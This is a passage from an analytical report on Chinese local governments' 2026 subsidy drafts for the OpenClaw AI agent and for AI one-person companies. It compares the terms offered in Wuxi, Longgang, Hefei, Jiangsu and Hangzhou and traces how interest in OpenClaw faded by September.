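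An official in an eastern province, speaking anonymously, told Nikkei Asia that she thought many of these moves were "simply following the trend". Her own city had set up an AI task force with nine working groups and was about to issue OpenClaw policies too, although she said the whole province had little foundation for an AI industry. "But you have to talk about AI all the time," she said, or risk appearing to lag behind.

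She is only one official, and her complaint doesn't fit every place on the list, since Wuxi has large chip and sensor industries and Hefei has iFlytek. But fear of looking slow would affect strong cities as well as weak ones, and it explains the timing better than any economic calculation, because nothing about the economics of agents changed between 7 and 10 March.

Officials also stood to gain. Afra Wang, quoted in *OpenClaw AI mania in China*, said they were racing to make theirs the district that "claims credit for nurturing the next wave". She said companies become assets of their host cities, which compete for talent and investment. The incentives could also reduce unemployment, since a graduate who starts even a small company is no longer looking for a job. KrASIA links the interest in one-person companies to worries about unemployment in a slowing economy.

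Cheng thinks local governments are shifting from counting the companies and workers they attract to counting active agents and the computing they use. In her view, high-tech zones are in effect bidding to host the most running agents. Computing use is easy to measure, and Sinolytics tells its business readers that this gives them bargaining power when they choose where to deploy.

The drafts partly support her view. Nearly all the subsidy packages include free or cheaper computing, and several would pay platforms to install OpenClaw. But none of the published terms includes a target for running agents or ties a company's payment to how many it has. The drafts also include large subsidies for the old aim of attracting people. Hefei would pay newcomers up to 300,000 yuan, and Changshu's help with buying a home is worth twice its maximum refund for an agent project.

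Her argument looks stronger in light of what came later. Chen (2026) reported in *South China's Guangdong launches first 'token loan'* that Guangzhou's Haizhu district offered in August to refund up to half of what certain companies spent on running or improving models, which is a direct subsidy for computing use. In March, local governments were still mainly competing for founders, and computing was one of the incentives they offered.

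### Imitation and waste

One objection is that much of this competition creates nothing. If a programmer who would have started her company in Wuxi goes to Longgang for a larger subsidy, the public pays more for the same company. When every district makes a similar offer, the offers largely cancel out and founders choose on other grounds. Cheng describes the districts' policy tools as nearly identical, so they had little to compete on except the size of the subsidy.

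Beijing was worried about local subsidies in general. On 13 March, Premier Li Qiang called at a State Council meeting for a "negative list" of practices that local governments may not use. MERICS, a German research institute on China, explains in its briefing *China's energy security + Postponed Trump-Xi meeting + Negative list for local subsidies* that local governments often keep weak companies alive with subsidies, which adds to debt and leaves industries with more capacity than they can use. MERICS doesn't connect the list with OpenClaw, and free desks for programmers are very different from subsidies for surplus steelworks. But a district that pays for computing nobody needs could also create excess capacity, on a smaller scale.

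The year before, local governments had rushed to adopt DeepSeek's model. The anonymous official said hers had pushed it frantically, but that her colleagues now mostly used Doubao, a rival from ByteDance. A chatbot is easy to replace, but a company founded around OpenClaw, with a lease and a product, would find it harder to switch. Global Voices reported that the city subsidies added to the craze. Capelouto (2026) reported in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* that the excitement had faded by September.

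Private money was also plentiful. Wu Shichun, a founding partner of the investment firm Plum Ventures, announced online that he had large sums for a good Chinese version of OpenClaw. One investors' meeting with 100 seats drew nearly 600 applications. Longgang's 10 million yuan would do little for a founder these investors were already chasing. It could still help someone with a useful but modest business, such as a better way to track gearbox parts, because the investors were looking for the next OpenClaw.

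The best reply to the objection is that nobody knew in March what agents were good for, and that small trials in several places are a cheap way to find out. Wendy Chang of MERICS describes the craze as a "test balloon", part of a Chinese habit of releasing new technology to the public quickly to see what works. She contrasts this with Silicon Valley's pursuit of expensive breakthroughs, but adds that the Chinese approach puts Beijing under pressure to regulate risky uses. *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, also argues that entrepreneurs benefited when local governments competed to support practical applications. China Policy thinks the central authorities were tacitly allowing the experiments.

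The caps make this reply fairly convincing for any single award. If Longgang refunds 40% of the cost of an agent system that turns out to be useless, it loses at most 2 million yuan, and the company loses more. But the caps don't limit total spending. Like Wuxi's proposal, Longgang's draft gives no overall budget, and neither do the reports on Changshu and Hefei. Xiaoshan and Changzhou do state the size of their funds.

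People also have to be able to learn from a trial. Longgang planned to give refunds for agent systems without a contest, while Wuxi planned to hold one, so comparing the two after two years could have shown whether selection by officials leads to better projects. Each place would have to record what the agents did and publish the failures as well as the successes. Longgang's text doesn't require this, and the summaries of the other drafts don't mention such a requirement. Districts that want credit for the next wave of technology have little reason to publicize failed projects.

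On 11 March the Suzhou AI Industry Association, with local companies and institutions, published a proposal calling for realistic expectations of OpenClaw, without anxiety or myth. Cang (2026), in *Suzhou AI association advocates for rational development of OpenClaw AI*, reports that the proposal discouraged hype and trend-following and treated security compliance as the foundation for using the software. On 9 March Suzhou's mayor, Wu Qingwen, had urged every ordinary person to "seize the tide of technological change" and said the city might subsidise computing for agents. Changshu, which Suzhou administers, had published its 13 measures that same evening.

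The association was not opposed to OpenClaw and planned to run a course on it on 20 March. Its most useful advice was to give the agent supporting tasks that are repetitive and can tolerate mistakes. Sorting photographs of gears for a person to check would qualify, because a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds, but rescheduling a production line without supervision would not. A district could have used that distinction to decide which projects to fund, but none of the published terms include it.

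## April to December 2026: what became of the drafts and of OpenClaw use in China

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published report that the Wuxi zone issued a final version of its draft, changed the sums, opened applications or paid anyone under it. The Wuxi government was still calling the twelve measures a draft on its English website on 11 March, and later coverage of the zone is about other policies.

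The zone may still have gone ahead with the plan. It could have posted final rules on its own notice pages or sent them directly to companies in its parks, and newspapers that reported the 5 million yuan figure in March might not have covered them. It could also have moved some of the offers into another policy. But as far as is publicly known, founders could not apply for any of the support in the draft.

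The zone promoted OpenClaw without waiting for the drafts to be finalized. A training camp on OpenClaw and one-person companies opened at Wuxi National Software Park on 14 March, four days after CNCERT's alert, according to China Daily's page of news from the zone.

In September the zone published an account of its selection as one of the country's first "high-standard digital parks", *全国首批！无锡高新区入选！* (2026), which 潇湘晨报 (Xiaoxiang Morning Herald) republished. The account names two of the zone's policies: an "AI Plus" action plan for 2026–2028 and a three-year plan to digitise manufacturing. It doesn't mention the OpenClaw measures, but this is weak evidence about what became of them, because the account is mainly about smart factories and park management and gives the two plans only as examples.

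On 3 December 紫牛新闻 reported new measures to support Wuxi as an "AI Plus" benchmark city. They come from the city, not the zone, and their title mentions neither OpenClaw nor one-person companies, so they can't be treated as the final version of the March draft.

### What the zone's founders could get in the meantime

Founders in the zone received help in 2026, but none of it is known to have come from the draft. On 9 June the city's market regulator launched trial guidelines for AI one-person companies at an event in the zone's Magic Cube Space. 紫牛新闻 reported that founders can register a company with a form from their one-person company community, without proving that they have premises, and can count data towards the capital they have promised to put in. The programmer in the earlier example could register her labelled photographs of gears as intellectual property, have them valued, and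 contribute them in place of some of the cash.

On the same day, the Bank of Communications launched an unsecured loan for companies in these communities. Companies have to repay the loan, but they get the money up front, whereas the March draft would probably have refunded their spending afterwards.

Wuxi Daily's *从“空间提供者”向“资源组织者”延伸* (2026), an August report on the city's start-up centres, says that companies in the Magic Cube Space were getting lower rents, a connection to iFlytek's Spark language model and free advice from its engineers. Elsewhere in Wuxi, a neighbourhood in Liangxi district was offering free desks for up to 12 months, with subsidised meals.

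Wuxi also hosted the final of Jiangsu's contest for AI one-person companies on 24 November. The winner of the industry track, Li Sheng, had built a system that forecasts commodity prices, using his earlier work in weather forecasting and shipping. He told 紫牛新闻 that one captain using his product could now do assessments that used to take 30. Li is the kind of founder the zone might have hoped for, with years of experience in an industry and a tool to sell to it. The city's labour bureau promised the winners continued help with money, premises and mentors.

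### Longgang and Hefei

Longgang's comment period closed on 6 April. The text on the district government's website is the consultation version, so it doesn't show whether the district later adopted the measures.

The clearest later development for Hefei is a plan for all of Anhui province, which 新浪网's *《安徽省推进人工智能OPC创新创业发展行动方案（2026—2028年）》印发* (2026) summarised in August. The plan calls for at least 30 provincial-level communities and 3,000 one-person company teams by 2028. It would also add a large amount of AI computing capacity and pay projects in northern Anhui 20% more than the standard subsidy. Hefei is in the middle of the province, so its founders wouldn't get the extra money.

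The provincial plan doesn't show whether Hefei's high-tech zone kept its offer of up to 10 million yuan in computing vouchers. But the city's one-person company communities continued. A photograph in People's Daily Online's *One-person companies gain ground as AI reshapes entrepreneurship in China* (2026) shows an entrepreneur entering one of them, the Starshine community, on 22 July.

### From OpenClaw to one-person companies in general

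After March, new local policies were mostly about one-person companies, and OpenClaw became a detail in them or dropped out of their titles. Qianhai's package in Shenzhen offers one-person company communities housing, loans, a shared pool of free computing, and a platform that supports OpenClaw deployment and connects teams to mainstream models.

Shanghai's Lin-gang area, which had published a plan for one-person companies on 25 March, made a similar shift. When it opened registration for a start-up contest on 29 April, every participant was to receive an OpenClaw agent to use as a partner, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Lin-gang launches global OPC AI challenge*. Its 25 May measures dealt with more ordinary problems. The main measure was "micro-address registration", which lets a founder register a company at a desk in a shared office (Lin-gang Special Area, 2026). Registration normally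 requires a proper commercial address, which someone who works alone with a laptop may not have.

Yangpu, another Shanghai district, issued its measures in final form on 13 May. The Yangpu District government's *关于支持打造 OPC 超级个体社区的若干措施* (2026) orders the district's departments to carry them out, which no known version of the Wuxi measures does. It defines a one-person company as one whose founder uses AI as a "virtual team" to do everything from the first idea to the sale. It begins with support for people, including housing and residence permits. Yangpu reached a binding policy about two months after the March craze, so the time needed to make policy doesn't alone explain the silence from Wuxi.

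Two drafts from Beijing are comparable to Wuxi's. In April the city's sub-centre, a new administrative district in the east, proposed *关于北京城市副中心支持数智创新OPC创新发展的若干措施* (Several Measures to Support Digital and Intelligent One-Person Companies). The draft would refund up to 30% of what a company pays for models and computing if its application produced notable results. The yearly limits are 300,000 yuan for models and 500,000 for computing. To reach the limit for models, a company would have to spend at least 1 million yuan a year on them, far more than most people working alone could afford.

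The sub-centre's limit on computing support is higher than Wuxi's 300,000 yuan, but the more important difference for a small company is its help with the cost of using models, which Wuxi's draft probably left founders to pay.

Yanqing, a mostly rural district north-west of Beijing, offered much smaller sums in its June draft, 中关村科技园区延庆园管理委员会's *支持Y-Hub·OPC创新社区建设的若干措施* (Several Measures to Support the Y-Hub OPC Innovation Community). A qualifying new company would get 20,000 yuan, and an especially promising one 100,000. New companies would also pay no rent for two years and half rent in the third. On the earlier assumption of 1,500 yuan a month, this is worth 45,000 yuan, against 54,000 for Wuxi's three free years. Yanqing's offer is therefore not much worse than Wuxi's for a founder with no chance of a robotics grant.

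The central government backed this broader kind of policy more than it had ever backed OpenClaw. Xinhua's *China's "city of the future" builds hub for AI-powered one-person companies* (2026) reports that a national action plan in June called for faster growth of AI-powered one-person companies. In October another national document proposed new kinds of employment and entrepreneurship in AI. Local officials setting up a one-person company community could now cite a national plan that named the idea, but when the March drafts came out there was no such plan to cite for OpenClaw.

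The number of communities rose quickly, though the counts differ. People's Daily Online's *Hangzhou sees rise of AI-driven one-person companies* (2026) cites a national report of a rise from 95 to 618 in the first half of the year. A Fudan University team, cited by Xinhua, counted 426 as of May. Some of the gap may be real growth in June, but the two counts probably also use different definitions of a community, since an incubator can call itself one without building anything.

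The growth in one-person companies also started before OpenClaw. Wuxi Daily cites figures showing that new registrations rose 47% in the first half of 2025, months before Steinberger published the program. By the newspaper's count, China has more than 16 million single-owner limited companies, 27.4% of all its companies. Many of these must be small businesses that have nothing to do with AI, but the figures help explain why the policy could survive without OpenClaw.

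### Jiangsu's measures of July 2026

The most important later policy for Wuxi came from Jiangsu, its province. In July, the province's economic planning, industry and data departments issued measures to support AI one-person companies (OPCs). The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu Issues Measures to Support AI OPC Innovation and Development* (2026) defines these companies and describes the kinds of support.

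It defines an AI one-person company as the smallest kind of organisation, with a single founder as its core operator. The founder works alone or with an "extremely small team", using digital tools and a network of outside partners to make something, deliver it and earn money from it. The company should have no more than 10 people "in principle", so officials can make some exceptions.

This definition is looser than the Wuxi zone's, under which the founder completes the whole chain of business alone. A programmer who hires a salesperson and two engineers clearly qualifies in Jiangsu but might not have qualified in the zone. Three equal partners are a harder case, because they are well under the limit of 10 but none is obviously the single core operator.

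The limit could also discourage growth. If a founder with ten people would lose her cheap office or computing by hiring an eleventh, she has a reason to delay the hire or pay a contractor instead. The Wuxi draft partly avoided this problem by offering high-growth companies up to five years of rent subsidy. Jiangsu could avoid it by letting companies keep their support for a year or two after they pass the limit.

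The provincial measures cover most of what the zone had proposed for small companies:

| Need | Wuxi zone's draft, March | Jiangsu's measures, July |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Up to 300,000 yuan a year | Lower costs |
| Data | Up to 500,000 yuan for labelling and 100,000 for purchases | A larger supply |
| Models | Reward of 500,000 yuan for a filed industrial model | Easier deployment and use |
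| Housing | Living subsidy of up to 120,000 yuan for OpenClaw contributors | Housing support |
| Customers | Refunds to factories chosen as demonstration projects | More chances to use products in real settings |
| Legal help | A compliance centre, to be explored | Legal services and guidance on intellectual property |
| Security | Least privilege, blocked directories, drills and certification | "Security governance and safeguards" |

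The province's English summary includes no funding amounts. Provincial measures like these usually set general priorities, and cities and zones then decide how much to pay. The Wuxi zone could carry out much of its March plan under the province's policy without ever finalising a document with OpenClaw in the title.

The provincial summary is weaker on security than Wuxi's clauses, which had gaps but included "least privilege", a rule that an engineer can apply and an inspector can check. A founder can't tell from the summary's aim to strengthen security governance whether her agent may open her customers' files. Unless her city added its own conditions, she would have only CNCERT's March recommendations to go by.

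### Subsidies that reached founders

Nothing is known to have come of the Wuxi offers, but founders in Hangzhou were receiving subsidies by October. The city's Binjiang high-tech zone had also published ten measures for one-person companies in March, including a 60% subsidy for computing. According to 孟, 肖 and 涂 (2026), *算力补贴“无感”到账，AI创业“轻装”上阵*, the zone and Alibaba Cloud connected their systems so that an approved company receives the subsidy as a voucher in its cloud account without filling in a form.

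Qiwan, one of the recipients, makes software that turns a one-sentence request into a finished video. It has a core team of eight and moved from Shanghai in August. Computing accounts for nearly 90% of its operating costs, because generating video takes far more computation than generating text. Its co-founder Pan Yuanbin said that the company used to pay the full cost of an experiment that needed 1 million yuan of computing, and that Binjiang now covered 60%.

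Another recipient, Chen Yufeng, sells a tool that drafts bids for contracts. He spends tens of thousands of yuan a month on computing. In October he received his first voucher, worth a little over 20,000 yuan. His company already had nearly 50,000 users and a positive cash flow, so it would probably have survived without the voucher. He planned to use the savings to improve the product.

Both founders spoke to Hangzhou Daily for an article about how well the policy worked. 孟 and colleagues don't quote any company that was turned down, but the article names companies, a date and an amount, which makes it much better evidence than a draft.

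The programmer in the earlier example would spend 60,000 yuan a year on computing and about 42,000 on tokens. This is what she might get for those two bills:

| Place | Computing | Tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuxi zone, March draft, if it refunded between half and all | 30,000–60,000 yuan | Probably nothing | 30,000–60,000 yuan |
| Beijing's sub-centre, April draft, at the top rate | 18,000 yuan | 12,600 yuan | 30,600 yuan |
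| Binjiang, if all her spending qualified | 36,000 yuan | 25,200 yuan | 61,200 yuan |

Binjiang would be slightly better for her than Wuxi, even on the most generous reading of the Wuxi draft, and she wouldn't have to wait for a refund. The difference would grow with her business, since every new customer would increase her token use.

Yuhang, another Hangzhou district, also said how much it was prepared to spend, which Wuxi's published terms did not specify. According to Xinhua's *中 항저우 위항, 'AI+OPC' 창업 생태계 구축 나서* (2026), the district provides up to 50 million yuan a year in computing vouchers and up to another 50 million in model vouchers. It had received 3,560 applications from one-person company projects and selected 687. If Yuhang spent the full 100 million yuan on those projects alone, they would receive an average of about 146,000 yuan each per year.

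In Jiangsu, 紫牛新闻 reported that Suzhou's Xiangcheng high-tech zone handed out its first token vouchers on 29 October at a meeting about its one-person company communities. Suzhou is next to Wuxi and competes with it for founders.

### Why interest in OpenClaw faded

By 1 September a Chinese tech outlet was calling OpenClaw a "relic of the past", Capelouto reported for the news site Semafor. The main reasons were that the software was hard to start using and tokens were expensive. Analysts argued that the craze had led people to overestimate the Chinese public's excitement about AI.

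The Chinese technology site DoNews reported that a major update on 24 March broke many users' plug-ins, including the one that connected OpenClaw to WeChat. A programmer can repair such an error, but a retired person who queued for help outside Tencent's headquarters probably can't. On 4 April Anthropic stopped letting users run OpenClaw on their Claude subscriptions, saying it hadn't designed them for such tools. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee, while someone who buys tokens pays more each time the agent checks the inbox. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, so the change directly affected few people there, but it removed one of the cheaper ways to run the agent on a top model.

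News coverage fell too. DoNews has at least nine items under its OpenClaw tag from 22 March to 4 April, and only four from then until 21 July. Three of the four are mainly about company finances or the cloud market.

The figures for actual use are much weaker. Capelouto reports that the United States now has more OpenClaw installations than China, but gives no numbers. The United States may already have been well ahead in March, at the height of the Chinese craze. Qi An Xin found that month that the two countries together had over 65% of installations, and separate monitoring data showed that about 23,000 of the more than 200,000 installations reachable from the internet were in China. If the two counts are comparable, China had a little over a tenth of installations and the United States more than half.

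Such counts are also a poor guide to how many people use the software, because an internet scan finds only agents that strangers can reach. If a user followed the official advice and closed the gateway's port, her agent would disappear from the count even though she still used it. A fall in the number could therefore mean that people had stopped using OpenClaw or that they had secured it.

Some users moved to products that were easier to run. In late March Baidu launched DuMate, a corporate version of OpenClaw with a sandbox and controls on what the agent may do. Tencent followed on 2 April with ClawPro, which companies can set up in ten minutes and which caps their spending on tokens. These products address the two complaints in Capelouto's report and fit Liu Wei's argument in March that most small firms should leave agents to established suppliers.

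Local support also began to move to other agent products. On 10 July a community for one-person companies opened in Chengdu, based on Tencent's agent product WorkBuddy. Tencent Cloud set it up with a local media company, and members get 4,000 free credits a month, according to 第一财经's *全国首个WorkBuddy OPC合作社区落地成都* (2026). In March, such a community might well have been based on OpenClaw.

In July, when People's Daily Online's Jiangsu channel visited an AI community in Changzhou, a company there was still showing a small computer called the "lobster robot", with a red crayfish on its case. People kept using agents even as OpenClaw fell out of fashion. In December People's Daily Online described Zhang Qianchao, who runs an online shop in Hangzhou with 80 AI agents that follow social media trends abroad, design baseball caps and answer customers. Zhang had no experience of selling abroad and set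 up the business in two months.

The tone of official coverage had also changed. Xinhua introduced OpenClaw to its WeChat readers in March with a warning about risk, while its October report on one-person companies is mostly about jobs, desks and computing. The Global Times moved from the dangers of OpenClaw's settings and skills to who controls the software, as in its July editorial on Claude Code. One editorial isn't a trend, but it develops the preference for homegrown products that Liu Dingding had expressed in the paper in March.

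### What a subsidy tied to OpenClaw is worth

A subsidy for one product loses value when people stop wanting the product, but how much depends on what the money buys. Suppose the programmer built her defect-tracking agent on OpenClaw in the spring, and by September the factories she hoped to sell to preferred something from Tencent. Her labelled photographs and her office would be just as useful. She would have to rebuild the connections to the factories' software and test everything again. But the written instructions in her skills would need only some editing, because they describe how to track a defect rather than how OpenClaw works.

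By this test, most of the Wuxi draft holds up fairly well, because the offers of computing, data and offices don't depend on OpenClaw's popularity. The payment of up to 1 million yuan to cloud platforms for free installation depends on it most, since an "OpenClaw service zone" is of little use if nobody visits it. The high-tech zone would lose little money, though, because a platform with few visitors would have few costs to claim.

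Longgang tied its funding more closely to the OpenClaw name. The heading of its voucher measure refers to "OpenClaw-type" tools, but the text below it offers support for "OpenClaw agent solutions". Winners of the smaller demonstration award would receive the title of "Longgang OpenClaw application demonstration project". A manufacturer that had switched to another agent might not qualify, or might not want the title if it did.

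The title of Wuxi's draft includes the words "and other open-source community projects", which gives the zone some protection if another open-source agent replaces OpenClaw, but the title doesn't determine eligibility. Xinhua's summary limits the living subsidy to contributors to the OpenClaw community, so programmers who had done equally good work on a rival project would qualify only if the final rules extended it to them.

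Companies' own products seem to have taken over some of OpenClaw's role, and the wording gives much less protection against that. A commercial agent such as WorkBuddy isn't obviously an "open-source community project", even if many of Wuxi's founders use it. The zone could have solved this by subsidising any agent that met its security conditions. But that would have given up one advantage of open-source software, which lets a founder inspect the code and move it to another supplier if prices rise.

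Dropping OpenClaw from the title doesn't end dependence either. Binjiang's vouchers go into an Alibaba Cloud account, so a founder whose product works best with a model that Alibaba doesn't offer gets less from them. Companies there had already asked for a wider choice of models, and the zone was planning to add more.
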